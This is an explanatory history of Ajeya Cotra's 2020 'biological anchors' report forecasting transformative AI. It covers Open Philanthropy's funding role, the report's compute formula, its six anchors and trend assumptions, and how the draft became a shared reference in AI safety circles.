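# The biological anchors report on AI timelines and its use as a shared reference point in AI safety, 2020 to 2026

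## Why a foundation wanted a date for transformative AI

In September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the American foundation Open Philanthropy, shared a draft report called "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors", known as the Bio anchors report. She estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), a system that could change the world as deeply as the Industrial Revolution did, and when someone would be able to pay for it. Her median, the year by which she gave TAI a 50% chance of arriving, was about 2050. People in AI safety, the field that tries to keep very capable AI systems from doing great harm, call such estimates timelines. Over the next few years many of them explained their own timelines by how much they differed from hers.

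Cotra's employer was also the field's main source of money, which is why people still argue about how the estimate spread.

### The foundation and its grantees

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007. Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started Good Ventures, a foundation, in 2011. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Tuna and Moskovitz still supply most of Coefficient Giving's funds, and ranks it as by far the biggest funder of AI safety. Besides AI, Open Philanthropy gave to global health, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and scientific research.

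By two rough counts, Open Philanthropy provided around three quarters of the money. The first uses 2019 figures from *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), published by 80,000 Hours. Effective altruism is the movement that tries to work out where money and labour do the most good, and 80,000 Hours gives career advice within it. About $40 million went to reducing risks from AI that year. The figures don't split AI funding by donor, but AI, biosecurity, other long-term causes and the movement's own upkeep received about $120 million together, and the guess for all donors other than Open Philanthropy was $30 million. That leaves the foundation with 75 per cent of the combined total. 80,000 Hours called all these figures extremely rough.

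The second count covers a longer period. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, lists about $336 million from Open Philanthropy since 2017. It also lists $53 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (which spends mainly the investor Jaan Tallinn's money), about $32 million from the short-lived FTX Future Fund and about $10 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy gave 78 per cent of the combined total. That total leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety teams and some large gifts in cryptocurrency, so Open Philanthropy's true share was lower. But the FTX fund did not exist in 2020 and Tallinn's had only just begun, so a researcher who needed a grant that year had fewer places to apply than the list suggests.

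A grantee is an organisation or person receiving Open Philanthropy's money at the time in question. The time matters because grants end, though many run for years. In 2021, for example, the foundation gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group at Berkeley, $11 million over five years. In a review of its work in 2019, Open Philanthropy listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation Ought and a class of doctoral fellows among its AI grantees.

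Open Philanthropy's staff recommended most such grants and Good Ventures paid them. A commenter in the forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* recalls that Good Ventures rejected almost none of them, so in practice the staff decided. Karnofsky (2016), in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*, wrote that the foundation had designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers. The beliefs of a few people at the foundation about when transformative AI would arrive could therefore affect a large part of the field's budget.

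### Money now or money later

In 2016 Karnofsky explained why the date mattered to a grantmaker. He argued that philanthropy often takes a long time to produce results, because much of what it does well is support organisations and fields while they grow, and that twenty years is soon on that scale. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that if he had thought the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was negligible, he would still have kept AI as a focus area, but at a lower priority.

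The date also affected which work was worth funding. Karnofsky had earlier given weight to the argument that dangerous AI systems would be so different from current ones that technical safety research done today would be useless. He later found this much less persuasive for a system that might arrive within two decades, partly because it might resemble systems researchers could already study.

The date of transformative AI affects whether a foundation should spend now or save. In a hypothetical case, a foundation has $100 million for AI safety in 2020, and unspent money earns 5 per cent a year after inflation. If it spends nothing, it will have about $208 million by 2035. If transformative AI arrives in 2050, the foundation will still have fifteen years to use that money, guided by what it learned from the previous fifteen years of research. But if transformative AI arrives in 2032, a foundation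 that waits until 2035 to spend will be three years too late.

Suppose the foundation spends part of the money in 2020 on doctoral students, who finish around 2025. They would then have seven years to work if transformative AI arrives in 2032, enough to train perhaps one more cohort, and twenty-five years if it arrives in 2050. Early spending on people looks sensible under either date, since a field can only grow from the people it already has. The expected date matters for how much money to hold in reserve. A foundation that expects 2050 can keep a good deal back, while one that expects 2032 should be looking for ways to spend it.

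Ajeya Cotra was working on a related problem when she took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2021. She was trying to estimate how much risk reduction the foundation could expect from its "last long-termist dollar", the final and least productive part of its spending on the long-term future. Such an estimate sets a bar for grants today, because the foundation should keep its money if a proposal would do worse than the last dollar.

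Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher whose own median was then around 2032, asked Cotra whether timelines changed anyone's decisions. He suspected that even if he could move everybody from 2050 to 2032, people would still choose their work mostly by how tractable and neglected a problem was and how well it suited them. Cotra granted that the effect on many individual careers might be small, though she thought many people, especially those early in their careers, would and should change their plans. But she said such a shift "would make a difference to Open Phil's prioritization", and that her colleagues were running projects that might persuade them of much shorter timelines than hers.

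The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that planners should consider the full range of possible dates, not only the median, because early and late arrival call for different preparations. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) recommends hedging immediately against the early dates while preparing more slowly for the later ones. A foundation that wanted to divide its money this way needed a probability for each year, which is more than Open Philanthropy had in 2016.

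### How large a change counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI", or TAI, comes from Open Philanthropy. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) briefly defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a longer definition, under which AI could qualify in several ways. AI systems could do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology that then causes such a transition. They could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or an AI technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself drive the transition.

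Karnofsky meant TAI to be a broader term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. A system that was excellent at scientific research but poor at most other tasks could count as TAI without being AGI.

Cotra quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. In her account, the growth rate of the world economy rose tenfold, from roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 to roughly 1 per cent after 1850. She therefore defined TAI as software that would raise growth tenfold again, from today's 2 to 3 per cent a year to 20 to 30 per cent.

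At 3 per cent annual growth the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 2 per cent in about 35. At 20 per cent it more than doubles in four. Cotra called 20 per cent growth "a very extreme standard" and said most economists would think even 6 per cent implausible in this century. An AI system that took over much of office work and doubled the growth rate would therefore surprise most economists but still fall far short of transformative AI.

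The definition requires only that growth would reach the new rate if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. A forecast of TAI for 2050 is therefore a forecast of when the software will exist. Slow adoption or regulation could keep growth low for years afterwards without making the forecast wrong. This makes the forecast harder to check, since two people looking at the same growth figures could disagree about whether TAI had already arrived.

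Open Philanthropy found that most people misread the term "transformative AI" because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had led them to expect something much smaller. To correct this, it wrote a note charting six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On those charts, the change after the first Industrial Revolution is far larger than the effects of the Black Death or either world war.

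Comparing forecasts of TAI and AGI can be misleading because definitions of TAI differ. TAI as Karnofsky defined it was mostly easier to reach than AGI, but Cotra's version requires economic growth to become ten times faster, which is arguably harder. A person can consistently expect AGI in the 2030s and TAI around 2050 if they expect some delay between a machine that can do what people do and an economy that could double every four years.

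### What people believed before 2020

In May 2016, Karnofsky gave Open Philanthropy's first public estimate, putting the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. He called this moderately robust, meaning that he was fairly confident a thorough investigation would also put the chance at 10 per cent or more. He was highly confident that it would put the chance at 1 per cent or more.

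He had looked first for published evidence and found it thin. Luke Muehlhauser, a colleague, had made a short study of AI timelines to inform the foundation's work. The survey they thought most useful, by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2014, asked prominent researchers when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 10 per cent chance was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But Karnofsky suspected that respondents had answered off the cuff, without building a model or breaking the question into parts. He also considered attempts to predict when affordable computers would match the processing power of the human brain. Muehlhauser's review suggested to him that this might already have happened, and that it revealed little about when AI would become capable. (Cotra's report would return to the brain, with a good deal more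 machinery.)

Karnofsky therefore relied mostly on conversations. His main technical advisers were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, young machine learning researchers whom he described as close friends. They and three others listed abilities that AI still lacked and discussed how researchers might develop them. Nothing on the list seemed clearly to require decades of trial and error, and the group's combined views suggested a chance of 10 per cent or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that the advisers were not a representative sample and that the conversations were undocumented, and he did not expect outsiders to be convinced. He saw no way for readers to reach the same view of the open problems except by becoming experts or forming trusting relationships with experts of their own.

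A chance of at least 10 per cent that transformative AI would arrive by 2036 was enough to justify working on AI. It was little help in deciding how fast to spend, because it is consistent with median arrival dates as far apart as 2040 and 2100.

In 2017 Ord privately asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford that studied risks to humanity's survival, to draw curves showing their probability that AGI would exist by each year. They did this without seeing each other's curves. The medians of the eight curves were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value is 2034, and removing any one answer doesn't change it.

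Ord gave these figures only on 22 December 2025, in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky 2025). In that post Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, charged that Oxford's effective altruists had held badly mistaken timelines. Ord was answering that charge, and his own median was one of the three at 2034, but he read the figures from the curves rather than from memory and included the two late dates. The sixteen-year gap between 2034 and Cotra's 2050 overstates the disagreement, because he had asked about AGI and she was forecasting TAI.

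In the same discussion the philosopher William MacAskill, also of Oxford, recalled a "Great AI Timelines Scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued for timelines of five years. Many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, thought ten to twenty years, and his impression was that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than the Bio anchors report did. This is only his recollection, eight years later, but if he and Ord are right, a newcomer in 2020 could not have learned from well-informed people's published work when they expected AI.

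### Deference and independent impressions

Suppose a man is having a house built. He sees that the roof is on but the floors are not, and estimates that the work will take six more months. A neighbour who has managed building sites for years says it will take ten. He trusts her experience more than his own, so he tells his family to expect nine. Six months is his independent impression, the estimate he reached from the evidence before adjusting for what anyone else believed. The change from six to nine is deference, because he moved toward her estimate out of trust in her, without examining her reasons.

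If she had explained that the wiring had failed inspection, and he had checked this and revised his own estimate to nine, he would have reached the same number without deferring, because his independent impression would have changed. The two cases look alike from the outside, and people are not always sure which one they are in. Ord separates his forecast before deference from his forecast after it in a footnote to *Broad Timelines*, but admits that he cannot fully disentangle them because his views come from talking to so many people.

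Deferring to someone who probably knows better is often reasonable. But when one person bases an estimate mostly on another's, a third person who hears both may conclude that two people have looked into the matter and roughly agree, and so count the same estimate almost twice. In a small field where many people trust the same few forecasters, this error can make one estimate look like a consensus.

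A funder's date gives grantees evidence about AI and also a clue to which proposals the funder will find worth supporting. An applicant can therefore plan around 2050 without having an opinion on whether that date is right.

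## How the report turned computing power into a date

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) first estimated how much computation TAI would require with the methods of 2020, then allowed for better methods, cheaper computers and bigger budgets. The forecast date is the first year in which a developer can afford the computation required. The draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, but Cotra also released her spreadsheet, so readers could change her numbers and see how far the date moved.

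Forecasters had compared computers with brains long before Cotra's report. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted AGI for 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Karnofsky had found this kind of comparison uninformative in 2016. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Cotra said that such comparisons left out the computation needed to find the right program, without which a computer able to run a brain is no use. In machine learning, training is that search, and most of her report is about how much computation it would take.

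Cotra used the date when the computation becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date of TAI. She acknowledged that TAI could come earlier if developers combined several specialised systems, or later if they had the computers but lacked suitable data or training environments.

### The formula for training computation

Cotra counted computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. She wrote the totals as powers of ten because they are so large. The number 10¹⁶ is a 1 followed by sixteen zeros, and 10¹⁷ is ten times as large.

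A neural network contains parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. The network attempts a task, gets feedback, and the training algorithm changes the parameters slightly so that the next attempt goes better. The total computation therefore depends on how hard the network works per second, how long it works before it gets feedback, and how many times it needs feedback:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

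- F is the number of FLOP the network performs per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a network takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second, which for a language model is three or four words. A fast computer can get through thousands of subjective seconds in one real second.
- H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the network must act before it gets one useful unit of feedback.
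- P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants that convert P into the number of units of feedback that training requires.

Cotra's central estimates were 10¹⁶ for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P. In her worked example she used 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α. She did not settle on a single value for H.

Her estimate of F starts from the brain's computing power. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had separately estimated this at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. Each fires about once a second, and Carlsmith counted each firing as one to ten FLOP. Neurons also do some processing internally, but synapses outnumber them by about a thousand to one, so this would add much to the total only if each neuron did about a thousand times as much processing as a synapse.

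Cotra then assumed that the network would need ten times as much computing power as the brain. She told Filan that things people design tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, often by a factor of about 100, and gave cameras and eyes as an example. She reduced that gap to a factor of ten because TAI would not need to do everything a person can.

Cotra estimated P from F using existing networks, in which each parameter typically accounts for 1 to 100 FLOP every time the network processes an input. She guessed that a network working at human speed would process between 0.1 and 10 inputs a second, since people speak about two and a half words a second and the quickest react in about a tenth of a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second, so a network running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra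 chose 3 × 10¹⁴, somewhat below the middle, because developers would want to keep the number down. This is close to the number of synapses in the brain, although she did not derive it from that number.

The constants K and α came mainly from a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues on how language models improve as they grow. With α at 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as much feedback. Kaplan's models had between 100,000 and one billion parameters, and Cotra applied the pattern to a network 300,000 times larger than the largest. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, released in 2020, extended the pattern to 175 billion parameters, but Cotra's network was still about 1,700 times larger.

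Cotra tried the formula on a smaller problem, a network that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person. She assumed one subjective hour of play per unit of feedback, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and about 3 billion parameters, which put the network between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Training it would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. (Her printed sum has 10¹¹ where the parameter count belongs, but the total is right for 3 billion.) At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would cost $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had spent that much on playing video games, so she did not treat the absence of such a network as evidence that current methods could not produce one.

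### How long a network waits for feedback

Horizon length, the time before a model gets feedback on its performance, was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A language model that predicts the next word can get feedback immediately. A program that plays StarCraft, a strategy game, may get none until the game ends ten minutes later. In evolution, the only feedback is whether an animal reproduces, which can take months or years. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible.

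Cotra's argument for a long horizon begins with how slowly networks learn. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on as much text as a person could read in about 3,000 years. DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, on 400,000 subjective years of play, while human professionals train for a few years. Cotra thought TAI would have to learn new jobs or new fields of science about as efficiently as people do, because otherwise it could not raise economic growth tenfold. She doubted that researchers could write such an efficient learning algorithm by hand, and thought they would more likely have to train a network to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution, which also produced good learners, got feedback roughly once per generation. She therefore chose a horizon of months or years as her default.

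There were also reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human trainers can reward steps that usually lead to good results later, much as adults praise children for doing their homework. A network might learn short steps of reasoning and then combine them. Skills that bring quick results may also be enough for a long task. A game of Dota, another strategy game, lasts about twenty minutes, but OpenAI's program played it well after training with a horizon of about two minutes. It won despite its mediocre strategy because it was so good at close combat.

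Cotra used a simple calculation to show how sensitive the estimate was to horizon length. Suppose a developer spends a fraction q of the training on the shortest horizon, one second, then the same fraction of what remains on the next shortest, and so on up to about 32 years. The average horizon is about 4.4 years if q is 0.2 and 15 minutes if q is 0.8. The required computation is proportional to the average horizon, so lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 increases it by a factor of about 150,000. Cotra told Filan that nobody had studied horizon length directly.

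She therefore divided the possibilities into three ranges and made each a separate anchor. The short range runs from one subjective second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The medium range continues to about twelve days, with a median of 8.8 hours, and the long range to 32 years, with a median of about one year. (One line of the report gives 8.8 hours as the bottom of the long range, but that does not fit its median or Cotra's statement that the three ranges are equally wide.)

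### Six anchors

The three neural network anchors use the same F and P in the formula and differ only in H. For the medium horizon, multiplying the central values gives about 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, roughly seven times Cotra's median of 3 × 10³⁴. The two figures can differ because she combined whole probability distributions, and the median of the result need not equal the product of the central values. This sevenfold difference moves the date by only a few years.

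Cotra called the long horizon anchor a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side. She gave an 80 per cent chance that the amount of computation it implies, or less, would be enough. But she put the most weight on the medium horizon. She thought that if the natural horizon for meta-learning is several months, the shortcuts described above could plausibly reduce it to hours or days, but that reducing it to minutes would be harder.

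The genome anchor keeps F and a long horizon but uses far fewer parameters. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes of information, and evolution searched through genomes, which are much smaller than the brains they produce. Researchers might be able to search through something equally compact. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network soon, but she was more sympathetic to using the genome to guess how much of the training must have a long horizon. But under this anchor the video game learner would have cost only two or three million dollars, and nobody had built one, which she took as evidence against the anchor.

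The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a brain performs in about 32 years, or a billion seconds, rather than on the formula. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used for AlphaStar. Cotra multiplied this total by about a thousand, which gave a median of 10²⁷ FLOP. She did so partly because networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and partly because babies may be born with knowledge that a network would have to acquire.

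She then adjusted the distributions for what companies had already tried. If TAI cost about as much to train as AlphaStar, roughly $1 million, she would have expected some company to have built it already. She therefore gave no probability to requirements below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduced the probability of requirements between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, by less toward the top of that range. This removed about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's distribution, raising its median to 10²⁸ FLOP, and about 10 per cent of the short horizon anchor's. The other four anchors lost less than 5 per cent.

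The evolution anchor counts the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time and that each performed about 10⁴ FLOP per second, like a nematode, a tiny worm. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, this comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She had spent less time on this anchor than on any other. She thought people could search more efficiently than evolution, for example by using smaller populations and clearer feedback. AlphaStar's training used less computation than one second of evolution, but AlphaStar could do much more than the earliest animals with neurons.

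| Anchor | Median training computation with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon neural network | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon neural network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon neural network | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | no estimate | 10% |

Some summaries give different figures. For instance, a 2022 visual guide by the research group Epoch AI puts 15 per cent on the short horizon and 20 per cent on the long, the reverse of Cotra's weights.

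Cotra told Filan that choosing the weights was the most subjective part of the exercise. As a check, she weighted all the anchors equally and got a similar median, and she got a similar result when she kept only the three neural network anchors and weighted those equally. Weighting all the anchors equally changed the chances of TAI within five or ten years a good deal more than it changed the median, because the lifetime anchor then counted for about three times as much.

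### Cheaper computers and bigger budgets

The second half of the calculation concerns how much computation a developer can buy. Cotra started from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025 and assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She set a maximum of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar. Computers had improved by about twelve powers of ten over the previous 75 years, and she guessed that the rest of the century would bring about half as many. Chips seemed to be approaching their physical limits, though new technologies such as optical computing might help.

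Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. This would then double every two and a half years until, around 2050, a single run cost 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP, or hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI reports that she compared this ceiling with past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. The estimate depends on developers believing they have a good chance of getting an extraordinary AI system for their money. Cotra told Filan that some readers found the ceiling absurdly high, while others thought it far below what it would be rational to spend on TAI.

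### How fast the methods improve

The remaining trend is algorithmic progress, the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A training method that halves the requirement changes the date as much as doubling the computation developers can buy. Forecasters often multiply physical computation by the gain from better methods and call the product effective compute.

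Cotra's main evidence was a single study of image classifiers, OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*. In 2012 the network AlexNet had reached a new level of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI retrained later networks, stopping each one when it became as accurate as AlexNet, and recorded how much computation it had used. By 2019 the best network needed 1/44 as much computation as AlexNet, which means the amount required had halved about every 16 months.

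Hernandez and Brown also cited software for solving mathematical planning problems, whose running time had halved about every 13 months over two decades. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, by Katja Grace in 2013, and did not examine it in detail because most of it predated modern neural networks. She relied instead on the AI researcher Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, who thought Grace's results were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

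Cotra then lengthened the halving time from 16 months to between two and three and a half years. She thought researchers were probably reducing the computing power needed to train image classifiers faster than the amount needed to train TAI, which nobody had yet built. Halving the amount for TAI might also require progress on several partly separate problems at once, such as vision, language and movement. These reasons don't establish how much slower progress would be. Cotra wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" and that she expected many readers to change her figures.

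She gave each anchor its own halving time and a floor below which better methods could not push the requirement this century.

| Anchor | Halving time | Median in 2020 (FLOP) | Floor by 2100 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 10²⁸ | 10²⁶ |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 10³¹ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 × 10³³ | 3 × 10³⁰ |
| Medium horizon | 2 years | 3 × 10³⁴ | 3 × 10³¹ |
| Long horizon | 2 years | 10³⁸ | 10³⁴ |
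| Evolution | 2 years | 10⁴¹ | 10³⁶ |

Cotra assumed that if one of the anchors requiring less computing power was right, methods in 2020 were already closer to the best possible. She therefore gave those anchors slower improvement and less room to improve. She told Filan that she had "basically made up" the limits on improvement with almost nothing to go on, and that algorithmic progress was probably the weakest of her three trend estimates.

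The compute requirement depends heavily on the assumed halving time. Over the sixteen years from 2020 to 2036, halving every 16 months cuts it by a factor of about 4,000, compared with 256 for halving every two years and about 40 for every three years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that Cotra said she had spent most of her time on the 2020 requirements and relatively little on the trends in price, spending and algorithmic progress.

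### One anchor worked through to a year

The medium horizon anchor has the largest weight, so it makes a good example. Its median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years. The affordable amount of computing power is FLOP per dollar multiplied by the budget of the largest training run. Both factors double every two and a half years, so the affordable amount quadruples over that period.

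| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest budget | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP | Required ÷ affordable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10³³ | 13 million |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $4 billion | 6 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10³² | 150,000 |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $16 billion | 1 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² | 1,600 |
| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $64 billion | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 3 × 10³¹ | 18 |
| 2045 | 1 × 10²⁰ | $256 billion | 2.6 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10³¹ | 1.1 |

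In 2025 the requirement is 13 million times what anyone can afford. By 2045 the two are almost equal, and they meet a few months later. Cotra's spreadsheet would give a somewhat later year, because its curves flatten gradually as they approach their limits, while this calculation assumes progress continues at full speed until it reaches the floor and then stops.

The requirement reaches its floor in 2040, after which only cheaper computers and larger budgets close the gap. The gap closes in 2045, or in 2043 without the floor. Replacing Cotra's two-year halving time with the original 16 months brings the requirement to its floor sooner, in 2033, but the date is still 2045. With the faster halving and no floor, the date becomes 2039. Cotra told Filan that her caps had little effect on the probabilities before 2050, which is roughly true at her own rates of progress. Someone who believed in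 faster algorithmic progress would have to change the floor as well to get an earlier date.

By the same arithmetic, the lifetime anchor's median becomes affordable in about 2028 and the short horizon anchor's in about 2036. The long horizon anchor's median doesn't become affordable until the 2060s because, from the late 2040s, spending can grow only as fast as the economy.

### The forecast in 2020

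These dates are only for the medians. Each anchor is a broad distribution, and Cotra's combined estimate of the 2020 requirement spans about 22 powers of ten. To get the probability for a given year, her spreadsheet multiplies each anchor's weight by the share of its distribution that is affordable by then, and adds up the results. For example, if half of the medium horizon anchor's distribution were affordable, that anchor would contribute 15 percentage points, half of its 30 per cent weight.

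The chance that TAI requires more computing power than any anchor predicts adds nothing to the total probability. Cotra set that chance at 10 per cent for 2020 and reduced it to 3 per cent for 2100 to allow for breakthroughs that might make an otherwise impossible project feasible.

With Cotra's best-guess settings, the spreadsheet gives a probability of about 8 per cent by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100, according to Epoch AI. The median is 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the probabilities were probably too high for the early years, when regulation or another bottleneck could cause delays, and probably too low for the later years, when researchers might have found routes to TAI that did not depend on scaling up the methods of 2020. Her own probability by 2036 was about 15 per cent, below the 20 per cent she quoted from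 the spreadsheet in her interview with Filan.

Cotra also released conservative and aggressive versions of the spreadsheet, because reasonable people could choose quite different inputs. Even her best-guess settings give a wide range of dates, with the probability reaching 10 per cent in 2031 but not reaching 90 per cent this century.

During the interview she changed some of the spending assumptions. Assuming that the largest training run already cost $100 billion instead of $1 billion raised the chance of TAI within five years from 3 to 10 per cent. If spending doubled every year instead of every two and a half years, it reached its ceiling around 2035, and the chance of TAI by 2036 rose from 20 to 25 per cent. With a doubling time of three years, spending did not reach the ceiling until about 2070. Raising the ceiling to 10 per cent of GDP mostly affected the middle and later decades,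 because budgets in the early years would still be below 1 per cent.

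## How a draft became the common starting point, 2020 to 2022

Cotra released her draft on 18 September 2020 on LessWrong, a forum whose members write mainly about reasoning and AI. In a short post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she linked to a folder of documents and asked for feedback. She had written most of the text before July and had not fully incorporated the comments received since then. She warned that many of the inputs were still changing and that there might be errors.

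She also asked people not to share the report widely "in a low-bandwidth way", such as by posting only its main graphs on Facebook or Twitter. She explained that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's "institutional view". The 2050 estimate was therefore not yet the foundation's official one.

By the end of 2022, more than a hundred posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum had linked to the draft. LessWrong lists them beneath *Draft report on AI timelines*. The count includes some posts twice because their writers published them on both forums.

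### Why it stayed a draft

In 2021, Filan asked Cotra whether she would ever finalise the report, and she said she had worked on it for so long that she was "very, very sick of it". She would have had to revise it and consult more people before putting it on Open Philanthropy's website as the foundation's own view, and this did not seem worth the effort at the time.

Some people Ajeya Cotra respected also feared that if the report looked too polished, someone in the technology industry might tweet it and encourage more investment in making AI more capable. Cotra was not convinced. When she took questions on the Effective Altruism Forum, she said that wider publication might help people understand what to expect from AI, and might help the foundation find out if its views were wrong. But she deferred to the others' judgement and chose LessWrong as a quieter place to publish.

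As a result, most early readers already took the risks of AI seriously. In early 2021 Cotra guessed that very few people outside effective altruism and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) had heard of the report. She had not discussed it much with outsiders. She and her colleagues planned to ask outsiders about timelines in a separate project that might not involve publicising the report. Economists and machine learning researchers who doubted the approach were therefore unlikely to come across it.

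The release drew little attention even among effective altruists. A user named Aaron copied Ajeya Cotra's post to the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2020, with her permission, and said he had found it well after it appeared on LessWrong. Nobody commented on the copy. Most of the report's readers on that forum probably found it through other people's writing about it.

### Forecasting tools, newsletters and interviews

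Cotra wrote a Python program that repeatedly drew random values from her probability distributions to produce a distribution for the computation TAI would require. She copied the results into the spreadsheet, which held a single forecast of computer prices, spending and algorithmic progress for each year. Ought, an Open Philanthropy grantee, converted the program for its forecasting platform, Elicit, and the release included this version. Readers could use it to enter their own probabilities for some of the inputs and see what others had entered.

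Cotra told Filan that she had tried Elicit and a similar tool, Guesstimate, while building the model, but decided against both because they were less flexible than code and not much easier to use. She expected most people to use the spreadsheet. Elicit made disagreements easier to see, but people who looked at others' forecasts before entering their own may not have given independent ones.

A monthly forecasting newsletter linked to the report on 1 October 2020, and a newsletter on AI alignment devoted an issue to it on 14 October. By July 2022, thirteen issues of the alignment newsletter had linked to it. On 3 October 2020, fifteen days after the report's release, a commenter mentioned it in a discussion of career advice for effective altruists in the Philippines. A page of further reading on emerging technologies, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 January 2021, also brought it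 to people new to the subject.

That month 80,000 Hours released a long podcast interview with Cotra. The host, Robert Wiblin, told listeners that Open Philanthropy was his organisation's largest donor. In a later episode, he described Cotra as "very influential in AI circles" for her work on timelines and other subjects. Hosts tend to be generous to guests, but Wiblin knew these circles well.

In the 2021 interview, Cotra explained why she had written the report. In 2018 and early 2019, Open Philanthropy was planning to increase its giving so that Tuna and Moskovitz could give away their fortune within their lifetimes, and it had to decide which causes would receive most of the increase. AI timelines seemed the most urgent factual question affecting that choice, and Cotra wanted to rely less on deferring to others and on the conversations Karnofsky had held by 2016.

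Cotra's starting point, however, came from those same circles. Many of the foundation's technical advisers believed that if a brain-sized model could be transformative, developers would be able to afford to train one within a couple of decades. Cotra expected to write a fairly simple assessment of their argument. She found the comparison with the brain appealing at first, but grew more sceptical in 2019 as she looked into it. Although she reached her conclusion by examining the advisers' argument, she had started from it, so her agreement with Karnofsky's earlier estimate is weaker evidence than it would be from someone who had started elsewhere.

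### Karnofsky's version for lay readers

In August 2021 Karnofsky summarised the report for lay readers in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog, Cold Takes. He called it "the forecast I find most informative" for transformative AI. He explained it without the formula, asking how much it would cost to train a model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when someone would be able to pay. At 2021 prices he put the cost at about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that would buy 10³⁵ FLOP, close to the requirement under the medium horizon anchor.

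Karnofsky replaced horizon length with the time a person spends on a task. To show why long tasks might not need long training, he gave the example of a model that writes an essay by repeatedly producing a good next sentence. He said the report's technical reviewers found its treatment of task length the most contentious part of the analysis.

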